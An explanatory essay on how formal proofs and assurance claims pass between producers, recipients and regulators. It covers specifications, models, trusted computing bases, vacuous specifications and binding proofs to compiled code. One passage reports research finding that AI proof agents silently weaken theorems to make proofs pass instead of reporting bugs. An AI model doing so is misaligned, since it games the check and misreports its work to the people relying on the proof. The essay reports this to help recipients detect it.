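# Passing formal proofs and assurance claims between organisations

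## What a formal proof establishes and what has to travel with it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, processor or other system has a stated property on every input, including those nobody thought to test. Researchers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic protocols. It long remained rare in industry, even among makers of medical devices and aircraft, because the proofs required doctoral-level training and a great deal of labour (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

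A verification has three written parts. The specification states in exact mathematical terms what the system must do or must never do. The model (not an AI model here) is a mathematical description of the program, processor or environment, and the proof is about this description. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification. A small program, called the proof checker or kernel, checks each step and accepts or rejects it.

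The organisation that produces a proof (the producer) is often not the one that has to rely on it (the recipient). For example, a company may buy a verified component and build it into a product that a regulator must then approve. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed sending a program together with its proof, which is called proof-carrying code. But the recipient usually gets a phrase such as "formally verified", which tells them very little. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop using the term "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved and what they proved them about.

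### A proof about three lines of code

The following function checks whether a message fits in a 64-byte block of memory. The input n is the length of the message body in bytes, and every message also has a 4-byte header.

```
function fits(n):
    total = n + 4
    return total <= 64
```

The specification has one property: for every n, if fits(n) returns true, then n is at most 60. In the model, n and total are ordinary whole numbers and the plus sign is ordinary addition.

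If fits(n) returns true, then total is at most 64, by the last line of the program. The line above it makes total equal to n + 4, so n + 4 is at most 64. Subtracting 4 from both sides shows that n is at most 60. A proof checker would match each step against a rule of logic or arithmetic. No step depends on a particular value of n, so the conclusion holds for every value.

Proofs about real systems are the same kind of object, only far longer. The best-known example concerns seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved its functional correctness, meaning that the C code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel. Kleppmann puts the code at 8,700 lines, the proof at 200,000 lines (23 for every line of code) and the work at 20 person-years. A longer proof does not need a larger checker, because the checker only implements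 the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) concludes that a user whose compiler is also verified has to trust the specification and the checker, but can ignore who or what wrote the proof.

### The four links

That is a short list, and in practice a recipient depends on rather more. The proof about fits is correct, yet a product that contains the function could still overrun its memory or fail in some other way. Four links have to hold:

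1. The specification matches what the recipient wants.
2. The model matches the real program and the machine that runs it.
3. The proof establishes that specification and no weaker statement.
4. The system in use is the one the proof is about.

The specification of `fits` only forbids accepting a message that is too long, so a useless function that returned false for every message would satisfy it. The seL4 project warns in its overview of the proofs that users may expect behaviour the proved properties do not cover. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI coding agents wrote security software and its specifications. It names "a correct proof of a wrong specification" as the remaining risk, and human review as the defence. A proof checker cannot catch this error, because the files do not state what the recipient intends. Even an ordinary component leaves much to decide.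 *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone must choose whether the property is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, and whether a request for memory can fail.

The model of `fits` is wrong for most processors because it puts no upper limit on numbers, while processors add numbers of fixed width. In 32-bit unsigned arithmetic, the largest n is 4,294,967,295, and adding 4 to it wraps the total round to 3. The function then returns true, and the program accepts a message of about four gigabytes for a 64-byte block, even though every step of the proof was correct.

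AI systems that write models make larger errors of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to describe how etcd, a database shared among many servers, implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and around 46% on agreement with the code. Producers can gather evidence of agreement by running the model and the program on the same inputs. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), a set of proofs about software that controls AI systems, reports more than 70,000 test inputs without a disagreement. This is good evidence, but it comes from testing rather than proof, and the paper accepts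 that its guarantees do not hold wherever the running system departs from the model.

A valid proof may also prove less than its reader supposes. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark for AI systems that translate informal mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proof. The informal claim, which was deliberately false, was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x.) One AI translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic an "if" statement with an impossible condition is true whatever follows it, so the translated claim could be proved even though the original was false. For this reason, *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge systems, says the recipient must trust the wording of a theorem just as much as the software that checks the proof.

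Proof checkers have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number of bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner, who works on Lean, recommends running several independent checkers on the same proof, in the hope that they do not share a bug.

Finally, the device on the shelf may contain an older version of `fits` in which somebody typed 640 instead of 64. With seL4, the mismatch is usually subtler. Andronick cautions in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some configurations. The compiler can also introduce differences between what was proved and what runs. The proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge* cover source code, but an unverified compiler produces the machine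 code.

A proof's trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for its conclusion to hold. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, published by the seL4 project, seL4's trusted computing base includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and hardware that works as specified. The proofs also assume that devices that can write to memory directly do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. In 2009 the proofs also assumed that the compiler was correct, but an automatic check of the compiled binary has since removed that assumption on some types of processor.

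The seL4 project advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead, because they are "much more likely to cause problems". The checker bugs of 2026 weaken that advice a little, but Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody had asked it to. A failure of an assumption is easier to find. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, with many generated inputs. The tests revealed a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in Lean's runtime, the supporting code underneath the verified program.

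Inside one team, people can maintain the four links by talking. The engineer who wrote `fits` can ask the colleague who wrote the proof whether `n` has an upper limit, and the person who builds the release knows which version they meant. A customer does not hear these conversations, so across organisations each link needs its own evidence: a specification the recipient can read, grounds for believing the model, a proof the recipient can recheck or a good reason to accept someone else's check, and a binding, which is evidence that the claim concerns this exact file, configuration or running system. The verified artefact therefore consists of the system together with the specification, the model, the proof and the versions of the tools needed to check it.

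### The parties and what they hide

In an invented example, a supplier sells a library that parses messages from bedside monitors, turning the raw bytes into named measurements. The supplier has proved that the library never reads or writes outside its own block of memory, whatever bytes arrive. A device company builds the library into a medical product, in which an AI model uses the measurements to warn nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A regulator decides whether the company may sell the product to hospitals.

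| Party | In the example | Wants to know | Wants to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supplier | How customers configure and use the library | Source code; weaknesses it has not yet fixed |
| Downstream team | Device company | Whether the proof covers its own build and its own messages | The weights of its AI model (the numbers that training produced); details of the product's defences |
| Regulator or auditor | Regulator | Whether the whole product is safe enough for patients, and who answers for each part | Other companies' confidential filings; inspections it has planned |

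The device company receives the supplier's proof and makes its own claims to the regulator, so any gap it misses in the library's proof carries over into those claims. The simplest remedy would be for everyone to disclose everything, but a formal proof follows the program closely, often line by line, so a supplier that hands over the proof also reveals much of the source code. The list of assumptions is sensitive too, because it shows an attacker where the proof offers no protection.

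Four technical devices reduce how much the parties have to disclose or take on faith.

- A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Two organisations can compare hashes to find out whether they hold the same file without sending it to each other.
- A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows which key holder vouched for the file and that nobody has altered the file since, but a signed falsehood is still false.
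- A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the secret behind it. With one, the supplier could in principle convince the device company that it holds a valid formal proof about the library while keeping both the proof and the source code to itself.
- A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's owner. It can also issue a remote attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the software it has loaded.

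Hashes and signatures help with the binding, and the other two help with secrecy. The device company must still read the specification and decide whether memory safety is the property it needs.

### Tests, audits and assurance cases

The regulator will receive other kinds of evidence in the same file, and they support different conclusions. A test result records what a system did on the inputs somebody tried. Keles describes a proof as a "for all" claim and a test as an "exists" claim. A failed test is easy to hand over because the recipient can repeat it. A proof's broader claim makes it more fragile, since one mistake in the definitions can undo the whole claim. Tests also have the advantage that they can run the real system on the real machine. A single test of the compiled fits function with n at 4,294,967,295 would have exposed the error that the proof missed.

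An audit opinion is the judgement of a specialist who has examined the system for a limited time. The recipient usually cannot repeat the examination and relies on the auditor's competence and independence. Audits and proofs are becoming less distinct. *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (Least Authority, 2026) reports that security audits are using formal methods more as AI tools improve, though Least Authority sells such audits and so has an interest in the trend. When an audit includes a proof, the recipient still needs the auditor's opinion on whether the specification and the model are the right ones.

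An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It can combine all the other kinds of evidence. The device company's case might cite the supplier's proof for memory safety, an auditor's report on the product's network defences and a clinical trial of the AI model. The proof would support one branch of that argument and have no bearing on whether the AI model recognises sepsis. A proof checker also can't settle what counts as "acceptably" safe, so people have to decide that and defend their decision.

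### Proofs that nobody can read

The subject has become pressing because AI now writes more machine-checked proofs than any recipient can read. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Proofs about software have followed. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines about the Signal messenger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries, and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts their proofs at 180 million lines. That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

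Besides adding volume, proofs that take little work to produce lack a signal that recipients used to rely on. Keles argues that this signal was the labour and reputation behind a proof: nobody expected a research group to spend years on a trivial property, and other experts reviewed the result and built on it. Conversation within the producer's team has also become a weaker safeguard. Gavran observes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) that AI agents leave a gap in people's understanding of the programs the agents write. If an agent also wrote the specification and the model, the customer may have no engineer to ask.

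Recipients can accept a proof they have not read if the supporting evidence is good enough. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, noted that no human yet understood how it worked. Within about a day, Lean's users had certified it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

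Those grounds cover the specification, the proof and the identity of the file. The question of whether the model matches reality did not arise, because the Riemann hypothesis is about numbers and no processor has to behave as the proof assumes. Alpöge had also published everything. The device company, by contrast, would be relying on a specification that no community of experts has vetted. The library it specifies runs on real hardware, and the supplier would rather not show the source code.

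## Stating the claim so that a recipient can judge it

The proofs about 123 open-source libraries came from a joint project that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced in October 2026. They concern test programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a single thread. Smith covered the project under a headline that used the word "Verify" and stated no conditions. Suppose the device company uses one of these libraries in its sepsis monitor, which has an ARM processor, a different type. Its engineers might conclude from the headline that the library can no longer crash their product. They will only find out that the proofs don't establish this if the claim reaches them with its conditions.

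### From fuzz tests to theorems

The project began with tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for crashes in open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a small test program again and again on automatically generated bytes. The test program passes the bytes to some of the library's functions. A fuzz test for the supplier's message library might look like this:

```
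function fuzz_test(data):
    message = parse(data)
    release(message)
```

A fuzzer can run this program on billions of values of `data`, but it can't try them all. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the project automatically converted existing tests into specifications, and that Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program fail. The test program stays the same, but the claim now covers every input up to that size instead of only the inputs tried.

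Starting from existing tests gives an AI system less freedom to pick an easy property, but it also limits what the proofs cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives an average of about two entry points per library, and a large library may offer hundreds of functions. The theorems do not cover functions that no test calls. EconoTimes describes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A parser that turned a heart rate of 80 into 180 would satisfy this property unless the test asserted something about the result.

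The proofs are in Rocq, a proof language with its own checker. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines for each instruction. (Keles puts the whole project at a billion lines, but OpenNET's figure per binary fits the total of 180 million much better.)

Trying to prove that a program cannot crash also turns up inputs that crash it. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. The device company can benefit from these fixes if it installs the corrected versions, even though the theorems do not cover its processor. Anthropic proved some libraries only after Claude had patched them, so the theorems do not cover older releases of those libraries.

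Two other proofs in the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the public standard for that compression format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython, the standard implementation. The project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and the real CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed in roughly 850, which OpenNET says were all known edge cases. Those figures are more useful to a recipient than an assurance that the description is accurate.

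### Writing the claim

A producer should begin by stating the claim in one sentence of ordinary language. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* does this well for Binder, a part of Linux through which programs exchange messages. The claim is that, for all bytes a user's program can send, Binder's message decoder returns either a valid object or an error code, and never panics (halts on an internal error). The company adds that the proof depends on one axiom, an unproved statement about the function that gives the size of a data type, and it lists the tools that connect the Rust code to the proof. The property was the first on a list from the code's maintainer.

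Next, the producer should copy the theorem itself into the claim and say where to find the definitions it uses, because ordinary language can be ambiguous. "The program exits normally" could mean that every run ends normally, or only that no run crashes. A program that loops forever satisfies only the second reading. Even "64 MB" is ambiguous, since some engineers count a megabyte as 1,000,000 bytes and others as 1,048,576.

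The subject of a claim has to be more specific than a product name. The Ethereum Foundation examined an announcement about SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM (a virtual machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof that a given program ran correctly on hidden input). The announcement describes verification of "the relevant RISC-V opcodes" (types of instruction) in one place and of "the entire core" in another. A recipient needs a list of the instructions to know whether these are the same. For an ordinary library, the subject is a particular compiled file, which the producer can identify by its version, patches and hash.

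The environment matters because the same source code can run very different instructions on different machines. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the example of `strcmp`, a standard function that compares two pieces of text. The RISC-V version in musl, the small C library that the Anthropic project used, has 14 instructions. The version in glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, has 316 for the x86 processor that Leip's team targeted. A proof about the short version gives no information about the long one. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM and link them dynamically against glibc, so the program loads a shared copy of glibc when it starts.

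Leip's proof about an x86 program shows how specific a list of assumptions should be. It assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's development machine, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, that nothing outside interferes with the program, and that the user has not changed glibc's tuning settings. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins. A customer who read only "we verified every run" would miss that exception, so the claim should include it with the other things the proof leaves out.

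Finally, the producer lists the axioms and tools used. A file can compile without a complete proof, because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step and Rocq has a similar command. Both systems can print every unproved statement that a theorem depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic briefly reported that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that a separate tool confirmed the theorem's statement was the one in Mathlib.

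The claim sheet below combines these items for one of the 239 programs. A producer would fill in the details under "Subject", "Axioms" and "Tools" that vary by program or version.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property in words | The test program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Property in formal text | For every byte string b and every run r of binary B on b in model M: if length(b) < 64 MB, then r exits normally (in outline; attach the theorem) |
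| Subject | One fuzz-test program, compiled for RISC-V and statically linked with musl; library version, patches and hash of the binary |
| Inputs | Any bytes, under 64 MB in total |
| Environment | One thread, in a modelled Linux process on a modelled RISC-V processor |
| Assumptions | The real processor and the real Linux behave as the models do |
| Left out | Correct results; functions the test does not call; several threads; dynamic linking; x86 and ARM; hardware faults |
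| Axioms | The list that Rocq prints for this theorem |
| Tools | Rocq and its version; compiler, version and settings |
| Files and contact | Binary, specification, model and proof; the person who answers questions about them |

The device company's engineers can tell from the "Environment" line that this claim does not cover their product, without opening the proof. They might then ask for a proof about their own ARM build. A supplier that cannot release every file should say which ones it can release, because the recipient will have to take the supplier's word about the rest.

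### How a specification goes wrong

A complete claim sheet can still describe a worthless theorem. Most program specifications have a precondition P, which the input must meet, and a postcondition Q, which the output must then meet. Verification shows that whenever P holds and the program finishes, Q holds. As *VerusEval* (2026) points out, every program passes if P is never true or Q is always true. Such a specification is vacuous, meaning that it does not constrain the program.

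The term comes from hardware verification. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues identified the problem in 2001, and checking for it has since become a standard step in commercial tools. *LASA* (2025) gives the usual example, the rule that every request eventually receives a grant. A system that never sends a request satisfies the rule vacuously. To detect this, an engineer can replace the part about grants with "true" and then with "false", and verify the rule each time. If both results are the same, the part about grants made no difference.

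Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot, because each may look reasonable by itself. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, taken from a reference work on mathematical functions. A translation back into ordinary language seemed faithful, but a review of the proof revealed that two of the assumptions, one about the order of the zeros and one about the completeness of the list, contradicted each other.

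A weak specification constrains the program, but not enough. *VerusEval* gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated postcondition required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so a function could return any list of that length and pass. *Re:Form* (2025) suggests that weakness is more common than triviality. Of 115 failed specifications that an AI model wrote in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, 60 were too weak, four were trivial and 51 did not verify. A recipient who checks only for trivial specifications would therefore miss most of the bad ones that the verifier accepted.

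Whether a specification is too weak depends on its purpose. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a system that does not count a program as verified if its specification covers only properties such as memory safety. At least one condition must relate the output to the input. Most of the Anthropic theorems might fail that test, but a customer worried about buffer overflows would still want to know about memory safety.

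The AI system that writes the proof may also change the specification. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for a successful proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of reporting a bug. FaithformBench, the source of the earlier example with 3^x = 5, found silent corrections of this kind in every specially trained translator it covered. They were worst in the translators that did best on correct statements. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose formal statements compiled in 89.5% of cases but were faithful in only 60.5%. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures, so asking a second AI model to review the specification helps only partly.

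A producer can make such changes difficult by freezing the specification before the proof begins. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on Signal, in which people guided one agent as it wrote the specifications. Other agents then wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. A recipient can ask who approved the specification and compare the hash of the approved version with the hash of the specification in the finished proof.

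### Exposing a vacuous specification

Imagine that two engineers at the supplier each contribute one assumption to a new specification for `fits`, the function that compares n + 4 with 64:

```
assume   n >= 64        (the monitor pads every message to 64 bytes)
assume   n + 4 <= 64    (the network drops longer messages)
prove    fits(n) returns true
```

The first engineer took n to be the length of the whole message, and the second took it to be the length of the body. No number is at least 64 and at most 60, so the theorem is true whatever `fits` does. Three checks expose the problem:

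1. Change the code. Replace the last line of `fits` with `return false`, so that the function rejects every message. The verifier still accepts it, although a useful specification would have made the proof fail.
2. Ask for a counterexample. A solver (a program that searches for values meeting given conditions) can look for an n that satisfies both assumptions and makes the broken function return false. It reports that there is none, even though the function is obviously wrong.
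3. Prove that the assumptions are satisfiable. The producer has to give one value of n that meets both of them, and cannot.

Suppose the supplier corrects the first assumption to `n + 4 >= 64`. The third check now succeeds because n = 60 meets both assumptions, but no other value does. Changing the code again reveals this, because a version of `fits` that ends in `return total == 64` still passes even though it rejects every shorter message. If the device company's monitors do not pad their messages, the specification covers almost none of those messages. A recipient should therefore ask for several examples of permitted inputs, including an ordinary one from its own product.

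Tools can automate parts of this work. *Beyond LLM Judge* uses a checker that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries the proof again. If the proof still compiles, the assumptions probably contradict each other. *KaPilot* (2026) uses Kani, a verifier for Rust, to catch specifications made vacuous by a precondition of `false`. Kani tests whether the program can ever reach each condition in the specification. When the code is secret, the recipient can ask the producer to run these checks and attach the results to the claim sheet.

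### How often acceptance means little

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how informative a verifier's acceptance is when an AI model writes both the program and its specification. They rebuilt an earlier system by Li and colleagues, which has an AI model solve small programming problems in Dafny and then translates the solutions into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, ten times on each problem in three problem sets. For every program that Dafny's verifier accepted, they recorded whether it had any postcondition and whether a postcondition referred to a definition in the separate specification file.

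| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of these, any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of these, postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Around nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as termination but not whether the answer was correct. Vempaty and colleagues attribute this to the design of the system they rebuilt, whose sample prompt contains no postcondition, only example results that Dafny assumes during verification and tests when the program runs. They do not conclude that 98% of the proofs were vacuous. A postcondition can be meaningful without referring to the specification file, and one that does refer to it may still be trivial. The result is best read as a warning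 about acceptance rates, since even a rate of 99.1% can provide almost no evidence that the programs give correct answers.

In their second experiment, they used their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions do not refer to the specification. They applied it to two sets of problems in Rust and ran hidden tests on the programs it had fully verified. In the first set, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%), and in the second, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%). A failure could come from a weak specification, an error in the translation to Rust, or an error in the tests, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

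Vempaty and colleagues also checked the specifications more directly. They turned each postcondition into a small program, tested whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and checked the preconditions as well. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) had specifications that passed both checks. Correct code is therefore poor evidence of a good specification, which matters to a recipient who plans to change the code later and rely on the specification to catch mistakes.

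### Whether to call anything "verified"

Keles wants producers to write "these properties of Y are verified" instead of "Y is verified", because readers can no longer rely on the labour and reputation that once supported the broader claim. He roughly estimates that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" a thousandfold. He notes that even the older, heavily reviewed systems had bugs, and he trusts a bug report more than a proof because a person can check the report directly. He therefore wants every claim to list what its makers did not prove and what a reader has to trust.

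Keles's second argument, which does not depend on AI, is that for some software no list of properties would amount to correctness. A database has a fairly precise job, but people judge a user interface partly by taste and by what its users ask for. Engineers can prove particular facts about an interface, such as that a button always responds, but it would never make sense to call the whole interface verified.

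The natural reply is that a proof with a short, stated list of things to trust already offers more than testing does. Leip makes a version of this argument, saying that the proofs are enormous but a machine checks them, and the parts people must examine are either much smaller or, like the processor model, shared among many proofs. In the Signal project, Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. Working directly on compiled programs also means that the compiler need not be trusted. Keles accepts that this helps, but considers what remains, a model of the machine and a model of a Linux process, still "huge".

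The reply is right about the value of proofs. Keles's comparison favours testing because he compares a proof with a failed test, which is easy to confirm. A recipient who wants reassurance usually receives passed tests, which don't show what happens on other inputs. Claude found hundreds of bugs in libraries that had already been fuzzed, which shows how much passed tests can miss.

But the reply does not justify the phrase "Y is verified". At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 130 hours to read 26,000 lines, and could not begin without knowing which lines to read. A property can also be weak even when the list of things to trust is short. In the experiments with Dafny, a recipient had to trust the same verifier whether or not a program had a postcondition. Keles's wording requires one extra sentence from the producer and prevents the mistake that the device company's engineers were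 about to make, so producers have little reason to refuse it.

Stating the gaps also makes a limited proof more useful. The Ethereum Foundation observes that even a weaker theorem with extra assumptions can help security reviewers concentrate on what the proof missed. With the claim sheet above, the device company's auditor could spend less time looking for memory errors in the code that the tests exercise and more on the ARM build, multithreaded use and whether the measurements are correct.

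## Tying a proof to the program that actually runs

Suppose the supplier agrees to prove its message library memory-safe on ARM, and the device company's engineers accept the specification. They still need to tie the proof to the code in the monitors they ship. Most proofs are about source code or a mathematical description of it, but a monitor runs machine code. A compiler produces that code from the source, a linker joins it to other code, and an operating system loads it into memory. Each step can introduce something the proof does not cover.

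### Where a proof comes loose

The code in a proof can differ from the program's source code even before compilation, because engineers often simplify a function to make it easier to verify. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how the company's engineers rewrote `fold_matrix`, a function in the cryptographic toolkit Plonky3, as `fold_step` for the proof. This is reasonable if somebody also shows that the two functions give the same results. Otherwise the theorem is about a function that the product does not contain. The same mismatch occurs when a supplier verifies version 2.0 of a library, then fixes a bug and ships version 2.1.

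The supplier's own code may stay the same while somebody patches a library it depends on. In 2006, a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian disabled two lines in its copy of OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, because a testing tool had produced warnings about them. Those lines supplied nearly all the randomness for secret keys. Afterwards only the running process's ID number varied, which left 32,768 possibilities for an attacker to try, and nobody noticed until 2008. A proof about the original OpenSSL would have stayed correct, but it would not have applied to the version Debian's users were running.

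Configuration settings determine which parts of the source the program includes and which values it uses. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes defects that proof did not catch, including an encoder for post-quantum cryptography (designed to resist quantum computers) that was correct for only one set of parameters. Customers who chose a different set would have got wrong output even though the code had a valid proof.

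Compiler options can matter just as much. The C language leaves the result of some operations undefined, and a compiler may assume that a program never performs them. In 2009, a Linux network driver read a value through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null (pointed to nothing). The compiler GCC assumed from the earlier read that the pointer was not null and deleted the check, which allowed a user of the machine to take control of the kernel. Linux developers then began compiling the kernel with an option that stops GCC from deleting such checks. A proof that treated the early read as harmless would have matched the kernel built with this option but missed the vulnerability in the kernel built without it.

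The processor can also change what a program does. In C, the type `char` holds one byte, which the usual compilers for Linux treat as a signed number on x86 but an unsigned number on ARM. If the supplier's library stores a heart rate of 200 in a `char`, the program reads it back as 200 on ARM but as −56 on x86.

A dynamically linked program loads whichever versions of its shared libraries are on the device. An operating system update can therefore replace code that the proof covered without changing the program's own file or hash.

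### A compiler with its own proof

A verified compiler is proved correct once, so the compilation step doesn't need a separate proof for each program. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues began developing in 2005. They proved in Rocq that if CompCert successfully compiles a program whose behaviour is fully defined, the compiled code does only what the source program could do. The compiler works in about twenty passes, each of which makes a small change to the program and has its own proof. Together, these proofs show that if a property such as memory safety holds for the C code, it also holds for the assembly code.

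CompCert's theorem applies only to source programs with defined behaviour. It guarantees nothing about the Linux driver above, because reading through a null pointer is undefined. Someone first has to prove that the source program has no undefined behaviour.

There is good experimental evidence that CompCert's proof has practical value. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, at the University of Utah, generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every other compiler they tested had silently produced wrong code. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors in the passes that Leroy's team had proved. The errors they did find were in parts the proof did not then cover.

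Anyone relying on CompCert must still trust the mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor's assembly language, the assembler and linker that produce the final file, and the tools that turn the Rocq definitions into an executable compiler. The theorem about the program and the theorem about the compiler must also use the same description of C. A Lean proof could not directly use CompCert's theorem, because that theorem was in Rocq. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported the compiler to Lean in six weeks, which makes this less of an obstacle.

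Other projects avoid part of the problem by writing the program inside the proof system. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) does this for an algorithm that learns how a system behaves by querying it. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof language, so the definition in the theorem is also the source code. The recipient must still trust Lean's compiler and runtime, and tests of the verified zlib found a buffer overflow in the runtime. *Keel* (2026) points to bedrock2 and fiat-crypto, which represent low-level programs as data in a proof assistant, verify them there and print them as C code. The recipient must then trust the printing step and the C compiler.

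Another approach is to translate existing source code into the proof language. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes this for the company's cryptographic library. The Aeneas tool translates the Rust code into a Lean model, and engineers prove that the model agrees with a specification they derive from the published standard. *signal shot pre launch* describes Signal Shot, a project that plans to do the same for the Signal messenger's code. In both cases the theorem is about the translated source, so the recipient has to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

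### Checking one compilation

Translation validation checks one output of a compiler instead of proving the compiler itself correct. The compiler can be an ordinary one with bugs. After it runs, a separate tool tries to prove that the resulting binary behaves as the source code specifies.

Sewell, Myreen and Klein published a check of this kind for seL4 in 2013. It has three stages:

1. A decompiler translates the machine code of each function into a mathematical function. It uses a formal model of the ARM processor and produces a proof that its translation is right.
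2. A second tool translates the C version of the same function into the same mathematical form, starting from the description of C that the existing seL4 proofs use.
3. The validator looks for points where the two versions should agree, such as the start of each pass through a loop. It then asks automatic solvers to confirm that they do.

The kernel's developers could keep using GCC. The check covered all the functions in the earlier proofs when GCC applied moderate optimisation, and most of them at the next level, where the compiler rearranges code more aggressively. Like the earlier proofs, it left out the assembly code and the operations that control hardware directly.

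The result holds only for one binary. If a developer changes a compiler option or installs a newer GCC, somebody has to rerun the check, and it may fail even if the compiled code is correct, because the solvers cannot handle a new optimisation. The recipient has to trust the solvers, the translation from C and the processor model instead of GCC. This is better because a bug in the checking tools does harm only if it hides a bug in the compiler.

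### Which seL4 has the proof

The seL4 source can produce many kernels, and each of its proofs applies to a fixed set of build settings, including the type of processor and the board. The settings for verified builds turn off debugging features such as printed messages and produce a kernel for a single processor core. A kernel built with multicore support may work well, but the proofs don't cover the extra code.

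The project has also proved more for some processors than for others. On 32-bit ARM, the proofs cover functional correctness and the protection of data from unauthorised changes and disclosure, and they extend to the binary. On 64-bit x86, the project proved only the functional correctness of the C code. A supplier could truthfully call either version a verified seL4, so a customer who needs the binary proof has to ask whether it covers their specific processor.

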